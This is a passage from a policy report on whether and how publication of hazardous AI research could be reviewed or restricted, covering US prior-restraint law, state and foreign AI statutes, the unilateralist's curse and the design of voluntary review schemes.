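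A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, set out policy options for open model weights. Its chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* covers outright bans, licences for firms that receive the weights, and a legal duty to release a model in stages. NTIA thought restrictions might make it harder to design biological weapons with specialised models, but would also hinder outside safety research and might drive investment and talent abroad. A badly chosen threshold could also miss real harms, since people make sexual images of children with image generators far smaller than the models NTIA was considering. NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and build the capacity to act, rather than restrict them at that time.

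### Rules on pathogens and on teaching weapons

The Select Agent rules, which rest largely on a 2002 statute against bioterrorism, cover anyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A private laboratory must register with the government, secure its stocks and submit its staff for background checks. It also needs approval before doing certain experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Unregistered possession can lead to five years in prison.

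These rules show that Congress can regulate materials and experiments in privately funded biology without much constitutional difficulty. They don't restrict publication, so a scientist can publish a pathogen's genetic sequence, or a computer model that redesigns it, as long as nobody makes or keeps the organism. The rules are based on a list, so they may also miss a new AI-designed organism that isn't closely related to anything on it.

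One federal law restricts the information itself. Since 1999 it has been a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute such instructions, with the intent that someone use them in a violent federal crime. It is also a crime to give the instructions to a particular person knowing that the person plans such a crime. Both offenses carry up to 20 years in prison. An honest researcher who posts a dangerous method has neither the intent nor the knowledge, so the law would not apply even if a stranger later used the paper to kill people.

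### What courts have decided about prior restraint

A prior restraint blocks a work before publication, so the public never sees what was withheld, whereas under a law that punishes publication, a jury weighs what the author did afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional but have never ruled them out completely.

The presumption comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's Minneapolis newspaper had accused officials of protecting gangsters, amid much anti-Semitic abuse, and a state court shut it down as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed that order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that officials could sue for libel after publication. He also gave some exceptions, the best known of which would let a government at war stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships. He gave no general test for exceptions, so *Near*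 left open whether a government could ever block publication of a scientific method on similar grounds.

In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified blocking publication. All nine justices wrote their own opinions, which makes the exact rule hard to state. Justice Stewart, whose test lawyers often cite, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Part of Justices White and Marshall's reasoning was that Congress had not authorised the courts to stop such publications, so the case did not settle what would happen if it had.

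*United States v. Progressive* (1979) came closer to that question. Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance, had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which does let courts stop publications. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He thought the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war.

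The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing similar information. The government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared that November. Warren's decision is the best precedent for restraining a private author's technical work, but it is weak because it was a trial judge's preliminary ruling and no higher court has decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

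The encryption cases of the 1990s concerned a licensing system, which is closer to what a law on AI papers would need. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and authors too little protection. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

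Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his students. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained a program, but required a licence to export the same program in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code also makes computers do things, so the government may have more room to regulate it than ordinary text. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid.

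Neither case offers much guidance on weights, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can read for their ideas. The Abundance Institute argued in a comment to NTIA that weights communicate information to a computer and that people have a protected interest in publishing them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. A paper written in English has a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection than either code or weights.

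### Could Congress require clearance of AI papers?

Suppose Congress made researchers submit any paper describing an AI model that can design more transmissible viruses, then wait 30 days while an agency decided whether to block its publication. The law would apply to every laboratory in the country, whoever funded it.

Defenders of a mandatory regime could say that Congress had passed a statute, which the government lacked in the Pentagon Papers case. They could add that the AI papers would contain technical instructions, not criticism of the government, and that the harm could be as bad as the one Warren feared. They could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, and deferred to the government's judgement about the danger.

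Careful drafting would help a mandatory regime withstand legal challenges. Pierce thought the arms export rules of the 1980s failed partly because they did not guarantee court review of each restraint, and partly because it was doubtful that Congress had authorised them. He proposed replacing them with a statute for limited review of cryptography developed privately without government money. The Supreme Court had already described the necessary protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, the court must reach a final decision quickly, and any restraint before that decision must be brief.

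The opposing case starts from the number of harmless papers that the law would delay. In the Pentagon Papers and *Progressive* cases, officials objected to a particular text, whereas a clearance law would hold up every paper in a category while officials looked for the few dangerous ones. Film boards were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, but it fully protects scientific writing. The Court in *Holder* also stressed that the ban left people free to speak and write independently, which a clearance law would restrict.

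The harm is also hard to fit into Stewart's test. Someone would have to read the paper, get the model to work, make the virus and release it, and could fail at any stage. A judge would ask whether the government could prevent this with less effect on speech, for example by requiring DNA companies to screen their orders. If a laboratory in another country could publish the same result next week, the government would struggle to show that the restraint would prevent anything.

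A law requiring clearance of AI papers in general would almost certainly fail. A much narrower law might survive if it covered only detailed instructions for weapons capable of mass killing and got each dispute before a judge within days. But it would not cover papers about making AI systems more capable, which are the ones that independent laboratories such as Conjecture most want to contain. The danger from these papers is too general and too far in the future to fit the existing exceptions.

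Congress would have more freedom to regulate what laboratories do than what they publish. It could require a company to assess its research for hazards and record the results, but let the company decide whether to publish. The company might still object to being forced to produce or disclose information, but it could not challenge the law as a prior restraint.

### What current AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have taken this less restrictive approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one template. They apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

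California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains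 that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law and reduced the maximum fines by nine tenths. A developer now risks up to $1 million the first time it breaks the law, and up to $3 million after that.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to having someone else verify them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

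None of these laws requires anyone to get approval before publishing a paper, and on the whole they make companies publish more. But they could support publication review indirectly. If a company committed in its safety framework to reviewing hazardous research before release, breaking that commitment could violate state law, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could check whether the company had kept it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandated transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. A company can avoid this legal risk by leaving publication out of its framework.

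SB 53 also lets a developer cut material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Legislators could write a similar rule for research that a company withholds, which would preserve a record for an auditor to inspect.

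Congress may yet override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules displace some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither move is a statute. The main bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states for three years from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

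The bill is being revised, and one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws should stand. Her party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. California published its own recommendations for further safety laws on 18 November. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as covering safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. The published summaries of these proposals do not mention clearance of research papers.

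The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Publishing weights can count as putting a model on the market. The developer of a very capable general-purpose model must then assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are free. Publishing a paper that describes a training method does not trigger these duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

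China regulates research at an earlier stage. Its science and technology ethics review measures, in force since December 2023, cover companies as well as universities, research institutes and hospitals. An organisation that works on sensitive subjects in AI, medicine or the life sciences must have an ethics committee, which examines a project before it begins. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health. Authorities can order corrections and bar serious offenders from state-funded research.

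This is the closest existing regime to compulsory review of privately funded AI research, although its committees review plans, not finished papers. The NSA's experience with Rivest's grant application suggests that reviewers of plans will miss some of the most important results. The Chinese list also combines categories based on physical danger with categories based on political control. An American law with a category like "mobilising public opinion" would violate the First Amendment.

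### What a mandate would add, and where it would fail

The virus-design model that four laboratories wanted to publish shows the gap in current rules. If a laboratory funded by a philanthropist posts the paper, code and weights, the Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply because it covers nuclear information. The Invention Secrecy Act matters only if the team applies for a patent, and export controls usually stop applying once the work is public. The Select Agent rules apply if someone makes a listed virus. A specialised biological model would probably need far less computing power than the state laws' threshold. China is the only country where the laboratory would clearly need a review regardless of its funding, and that review would take place before the research began.

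An American mandate would cover this laboratory and the company with no federal contracts. It would also bind their domestic competitors, which no funding rule or voluntary scheme can guarantee, so a laboratory that held back a paper would not have to worry that one of them would publish first.

An American statute could not bind laboratories abroad, just as Szilard could not stop Joliot from publishing. If a foreign group published a restricted method, the restriction would still bind American researchers but would no longer protect anyone, much as Hansen's letter made the injunction against *The Progressive* pointless.

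Vague categories would cause more trouble in a mandatory regime than in a voluntary one. If a voluntary scheme asks for papers on "dangerous capabilities", authors who are unsure can ignore the request. If they risked prison or a large fine, cautious authors would submit harmless work for review or abandon it. A precise list would be fairer but would miss whatever its drafters had not foreseen.

The shortage of reviewers may be the hardest problem to solve, because the Constitution makes it worse by letting an agency hold a paper only briefly. The agency would need enough experts to read the paper and persuade a judge in that time, which the Commerce Department's AI center would struggle to do on its present budget. If the deadline passed without a decision, the law could allow the paper to be published unread, but then an overloaded agency would miss dangerous work just as a voluntary reviewer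 would. If the law instead kept the paper blocked, a court would probably strike down that rule.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Regime and status | Trigger | Who is covered | What officials or others review | Sanction | Main gap for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, in force | Information about nuclear weapons or materials | Everyone | Any disclosure of Restricted Data | Injunction; prison, up to life | Covers no other subject |
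| Invention Secrecy Act, in force | Patent application | Inventors, public or private | The application | Loss of patent rights; fine; up to two years in prison | Researchers need not seek a patent |
| Export controls, in force; 2025 rule on weights withdrawn | Transfer of listed items or technology abroad or to a foreign national | Everyone | Licence application | Fines; up to 20 years in prison | Excludes most published work and fundamental research |
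| Select Agent rules, in force | Possession, use or transfer of listed pathogens and toxins | Any person or laboratory | Security, staff and certain experiments | Fines; prison | Leaves out papers and purely computational work |
| California SB 53, in force | Training a model above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Published frameworks, model reports and incidents | Up to $1m per violation | Requires disclosure, not clearance of papers |
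| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, with a link to New York | The same | Much the same | Up to $1m, then $3m | The same |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | The same computing threshold | The same | The same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Up to $1m, then $3m | Auditors check compliance, not individual papers |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models enforceable since August 2026 | Putting a model on the EU market | Developers, wherever they are based | Model risks, documents and incidents | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m | Excludes research before release |
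| China's ethics review measures, in force | Starting research with ethical risks | Companies, universities, institutes and hospitals | Research plans | Orders to correct; bars on state-funded research | Reviews plans, so it can miss unexpected results |

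## When does a lab have reason to submit and comply?

A lab with no legal obligation to submit a paper for review has to decide whether to do so, and then whether to follow the reviewers' advice. Submitting takes time and reveals the lab's plans to outsiders. If the lab then complies, it may lose credit for its discovery to a rival that publishes first. Most of the benefit of holding back a dangerous result goes to other people, and a rival may publish it anyway.

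### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why even well-meaning groups publish too much. Suppose several labs make the same hazardous discovery. Each wants to publish only if publication would do more good than harm, but each may misjudge the effect. Any one lab can make the result public, so the most optimistic lab in effect decides for everyone. The more labs there are, the more likely it is that one of them has made a serious mistake. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

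If each of N labs independently has probability p of publishing a harmful result, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N labs hold back. For ten labs, each with a 10% chance of publishing, it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one publishes, even though none of them is reckless and each makes the right decision nine times out of ten.

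The probability p depends on how much the labs' estimates vary. Bostrom and colleagues treat each estimate as the true value of publishing plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, so that publishing is clearly harmful, a single lab will still judge it worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four labs, the chance that at least one publishes is about half.

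They offer the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible real case. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission might make a bomb possible, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. Others who had realised the same thing may also have been keeping quiet. When war broke out, he decided that Britain needed to know and told his colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

A lab can allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it should believe if every other lab with the same result has decided against publishing, because its own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, each lab should publish only if it estimates the value of publishing at more than 0.54 when two labs have the result, or more than 1 when four do. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, likewise argues against the view that the curse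 affects all agents, however rational. But a lab needs to know roughly how many others have the result, which is hard to guess when companies keep their research private.

The 65% figure also depends on the labs making independent mistakes. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten labs always made the same mistake, the chance of publication would be only 10%. On the other hand, Bostrom and colleagues assume everyone acts for the common good. A company that expects publication to attract investors or staff may publish more readily than their model suggests.

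### What a shared veto changes

Suppose eight of the ten labs agree that none of them will publish if any one objects. If the veto never fails, only the two labs outside the agreement can release the result, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

A lab's reason to join depends heavily on how many others have joined. If one lab out of ten decides never to publish such results, the overall risk falls only from 65% to 61%. If seven labs have already joined, the eighth reduces it from 27% to 19%, a drop about twice as large. A lab might therefore refuse to join first but be willing to join eighth, so a voluntary scheme has the most trouble recruiting when it has few members.

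The veto creates the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic lab decides for everyone, and it does harm when that lab is wrong. Suppose publishing a result would do more good than harm, but each of the eight labs has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. An outsider with the same result may publish it anyway, but if only the group has it, the public is more likely than not to lose a useful discovery.

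A majority vote avoids much of this. If the eight labs make independent mistakes at the same 10% rate and a tie blocks publication, they will approve a harmful result less than once in 2,000 times and block a good one about once in 200. Bostrom and colleagues also found that majority voting did nearly as well as perfect knowledge in their five-agent model. They acknowledge that a vote among those able to publish excludes others affected by publication. An AI company could also lose a vote to competitors who benefit if its work goes unpublished.

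Scientists have sometimes agreed on restraint without a formal vote. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The pause applied to experiments rather than papers, had a clear purpose, and lasted less than a year.

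There is also a serious argument against asking researchers to defer to a group at all. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal deference might not have made history go better, because much progress came from people whose contemporaries opposed them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further and argues that dissenters already risk their jobs and reputations, so another rule in favour of conformity would slow progress generally. It makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, but says that people in those fields already understand the dangers and that altruists who act alone are a minor problem.

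The last point is less convincing for AI, where researchers often disagree about whether a new method is dangerous at all. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a better test of when the curse matters. A chemist with a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials are designed to catch them. The curse is more worrying for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, which lack such safeguards. Armstrong thought future AI combined all three. No later trial can catch a mistaken decision to publish. The case for deferring to others is therefore strongest for the few results that could do severe, irreversible harm, and weak for ordinary AI papers.

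### How much could a scheme keep back?

The effect of a review scheme depends on more than how many labs join. As a simple illustration, suppose that

share of hazardous findings kept back = participation × detection × compliance × (1 − chance of independent release)

Participation is the share of hazardous findings that labs submit. Detection is the share of those that reviewers recognise as hazardous, and compliance is the share of recognised hazards that labs withhold. The last term accounts for someone else finding and releasing the same thing. The values in the table are invented to show how the calculation works.

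| Scheme | Participation | Detection | Compliance | Chance of independent release | Kept back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Mandatory | 1 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 41% |
| Voluntary, with better reviewers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 39% |

The voluntary scheme withholds only 30% of hazardous findings, even though most labs take part and nearly all of those comply with reviewers' requests. Under a mandate, every lab submits and almost every lab complies, but the share rises only to 41%, and full compliance would raise it only to 42%.

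A mandate doesn't improve detection, because reviewers are no better at spotting what is dangerous in a paper when the lab was forced to submit it. It may make detection worse if it sends more papers to the same few experts. A mandate also can't prevent rediscovery. It might lower the 0.4 somewhat by binding American rivals, but it wouldn't bind researchers abroad. In this example, raising detection to 0.9 in a voluntary scheme does almost as much good as the mandate.

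The formula leaves out harmless papers. Suppose labs produce 1,000 papers, of which 20 are hazardous, and reviewers wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. Labs would withhold about two more hazardous papers under the mandatory scheme than under the voluntary one, but also about 13 more harmless papers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the two hazardous papers are. If one would help someone start a pandemic, most people would accept losing the 13 harmless ones.

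The formula also treats every hazardous finding as equally likely to reach the reviewers. Careful labs are probably the most willing to join, so the 20% of findings that stay outside a voluntary scheme might include some of the worst. That would make the mandate more valuable than the table suggests. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the benefit of delay, since it counts a finding as released even if a rival takes a year to rediscover it.

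### Conditions from private funders

For an independent lab funded by donations, a donor's terms are the closest equivalent to a federal grant condition. Private funders of biology have begun to agree on such terms. On 20 June 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, launched a pact for research funders. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) names the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund as the other founding signatories. Under NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), signatories promise to check whether the researchers they fund follow good safety and security practice, and to put a person or team in charge of reviews before and after funding.

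NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* applies this to publication. For a high-risk proposal, the funder asks whether the researchers have a pre-publication plan that identifies sensitive data, sets out who must approve its release and explains how they will limit information hazards. If they have no plan, the funder helps them write one. The researchers must also plan to pause and notify the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous, which helps with results that reviewers could not have foreseen from the proposal. Funders are responsible for writing compliance requirements into their agreements, and they can decline a proposal if the applicant lacks the means to manage its security.

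This is close to publication review by contract, but it doesn't yet cover the virus-design model that four laboratories wanted to publish. NTI is still developing its guidance for purely computational work and says a separate framework for AI-enabled biological design is coming. In the meantime, a donor can apply its own rules, and there is at least one precedent in AI. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reports that in 2021 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI began requiring approval from an ethics board before any project it funded could start, though the board reviewed plans rather than finished papers.

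A donor's influence depends on how easily the lab can replace the money. A lab with one large donor can hardly refuse its terms, but a lab with five can drop the strictest unless they all set the same terms. Common terms have some support among large funders. Open Philanthropy, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Kavli Foundation attended a forum on the compact in October 2024, according to NTI, though attending didn't commit them to it. Donors also have weaker remedies than federal agencies. They can stop paying or perhaps sue for breach of contract, but they can't debar a lab from other funders' grants or claim triple damages under the False Claims Act.

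### Contracts, insurance and computing power

Companies that sell to the government have a different reason to comply. The Defense Department already requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to meet cybersecurity standards, and agencies could similarly require bidders to show that they review hazardous research before publishing it. A lab with no government customers could ignore that requirement. The warning about future eligibility in the 2026 life sciences policy creates similar but vaguer pressure.

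Insurers can influence companies that have no government customers. Many insurers refuse to cover a business against hacking unless its staff use more than a password to log in. An insurer could similarly ask an AI lab about its publication procedures, but only if the insurer expected to pay claims arising from a paper.

American courts make such claims difficult. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms sued its publisher. A federal appeals court ruled against them and declined to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let a case go ahead over a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book, and an honest researcher would have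 no such intent. Liability is therefore a weak reason to review a paper, though it might be a stronger reason to review model weights, which a court could more easily compare to a product.

Labs that train large models would have a stronger reason to comply if their access to computing power depended on it, because most of them rent computers from a few cloud companies. These companies can cut off a customer who breaks their terms. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying it had failed to remove violent posts, and the site went offline for weeks. A cloud company's terms could require customers with very large training runs to have their hazardous research reviewed.

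No cloud company is publicly known to do this, and there are good reasons to hesitate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves and own parts of other developers. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter, Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have a financial interest in what OpenAI's rivals could publish. Cloud companies also see how much computing a customer uses but not what is in its next paper, so they might never notice a small team with a clever method that needs very little computing.

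### Pressure from employees

Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so a company has reason to listen to them. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

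The signatories wanted coordination because they doubted that any company could act alone, which is consistent with the 65% example, but they disagreed about what to do. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to design the arrangements themselves before the government stepped in.

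Publication also divides staff, because papers help researchers find their next job. The Google employees who supported Gebru wanted fewer restrictions on publishing. Staff are therefore more likely to support a scheme that protects their credit and gives reasons for its decisions than one that lets managers refuse papers. Threatening to leave gives staff less influence when the company can easily hire someone else or give the work to AI agents.

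### Could an agreement to withhold research break antitrust law?

A shared veto among competitors also creates a legal risk, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, without asking whether they did any harm. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

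An agreement between labs to withhold research might or might not violate antitrust law. Labs don't usually sell their papers, so a court might not regard fewer papers as less output. But outsiders build products from published methods, and an agreement that kept a method from everyone else while its members went on using it would look much like protection from competition. A good motive might not make the agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

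The companies themselves raised the antitrust issue in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling on AI developers to slow down until safety research caught up. He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination might need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic proposed a limited waiver, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could work together on safety without one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies are seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The standfirst of Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

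Four AI chatbot subscribers have already filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They date the coordination to a July statement about competitive pressure, apparently the one that the employees signed. The case concerns the pace of development rather than publication, and the fact that it was filed doesn't show that it has merit. But it gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to advise against joining any scheme with competitors.

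Antitrust officials have been more encouraging about narrow cooperation than about an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading lab with a concern. Companies can also ask the department, through its business review process, whether it would challenge a planned arrangement.

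In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the two agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, as long as they did not exchange information on prices, output or business plans. Labs could probably use the same approach to warn each other about a dangerous capability. An agreement to delay papers on training methods would be harder to fit under the statement, since Mondaq cautions that it doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

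More general guidance is missing. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they were working on an update in July. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

The legal advice conflicts with the best remedy for the unilateralist's curse, because antitrust lawyers tell competitors to make their own decisions and Bostrom and colleagues would have labs defer to the group. An independent reviewer could partly resolve this conflict. Each lab would submit its papers separately, the reviewer would apply published criteria without passing secrets between competitors, and each lab would decide for itself whether to comply. The reviewer couldn't stop an overoptimistic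 lab from publishing, but the lab would at least hear another opinion first.

### Making review worth joining

Labs have more reason to join a scheme that places little burden on them. Wasil and colleagues looked at the handling of sensitive information in biology, computer security and nuclear technology. They then proposed that AI labs set up review boards with members from their technical safety, governance and security teams. A lab could run such a board alone or share an outside one with other labs.

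A company in a race cares most about speed. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting review to about two weeks. The board would first skim each paper and exempt most of them. Wasil and colleagues expected a large lab to send only three to ten decisions a year to full review. They made that estimate when OpenAI's research index listed 18 publications for 2022, and it would be far too low for a lab that can release 722 manuscripts in a day. To give quick answers now, a scheme would need more reviewers or a narrower range of subjects. If the reviewers missed the deadline, the lab should be free to publish.

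Confidentiality matters because any reader might leak the paper, as Merkle found when a colleague passed on his draft. If each person has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that at least one of 100 people leaks it is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. Wasil and colleagues give 60%, which is roughly the chance that nobody does. The chance of a leak is 92% with 500 people and about 5% with a panel of ten. A scheme should therefore show each paper to as few people as possible. It can show the most sensitive details to even fewer, and release them later through a managed access system like the one at IBBIS.

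Researchers also want credit for being first. Under what Wasil and colleagues call "responsive release", a lab puts a dated copy of its paper in a private, encrypted archive, with a statement explaining why it has not published. If another team later publishes much the same finding, the first lab can release its paper and prove its date. If nobody does so within a set time, the lab may choose to publish anyway. Robert Hooke similarly announced his law of springs as an anagram in the seventeenth century, which established his claim without revealing the discovery.

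The archive would protect credit only in part. Journalists and other researchers would probably divide their attention between the two papers, and someone would have to judge whether the findings were similar enough to trigger release. The archive also works less well when the lab had a large lead, because a company that could have used the paper to attract investors a year earlier gains little from proof that it had the result first.

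An appeal gives authors some protection against an overcautious reviewer. Wasil and colleagues would let a research team argue that the benefits of publishing, for example to safety research, outweigh the risks. The appeal should go to people who did not make the original decision, and they should explain their ruling to the authors even if they can't explain it publicly. Without such an appeal, a researcher who has one good paper refused may not submit the next one.

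Authors are more likely to accept advice from an expert who understands their work, and such an expert is more likely to notice a hazard that they missed. But a lab's own experts may fear retaliation if they oppose a paper that its leaders want to publish, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge, and experts from competing labs may benefit if the paper is refused. University researchers and retired industry scientists would have fewer conflicts, but someone would have to pay them, and they might need training on new methods that only the companies know.

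Some agreements also give members something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. A review scheme could similarly offer its members early warnings about dangerous capabilities, or safety results that other members had not yet published. A small lab might consider these benefits worth a two-week delay. But if the benefits were large, excluding some competitors could raise the antitrust problem again, so membership would need to be open to any lab that accepted the rules.
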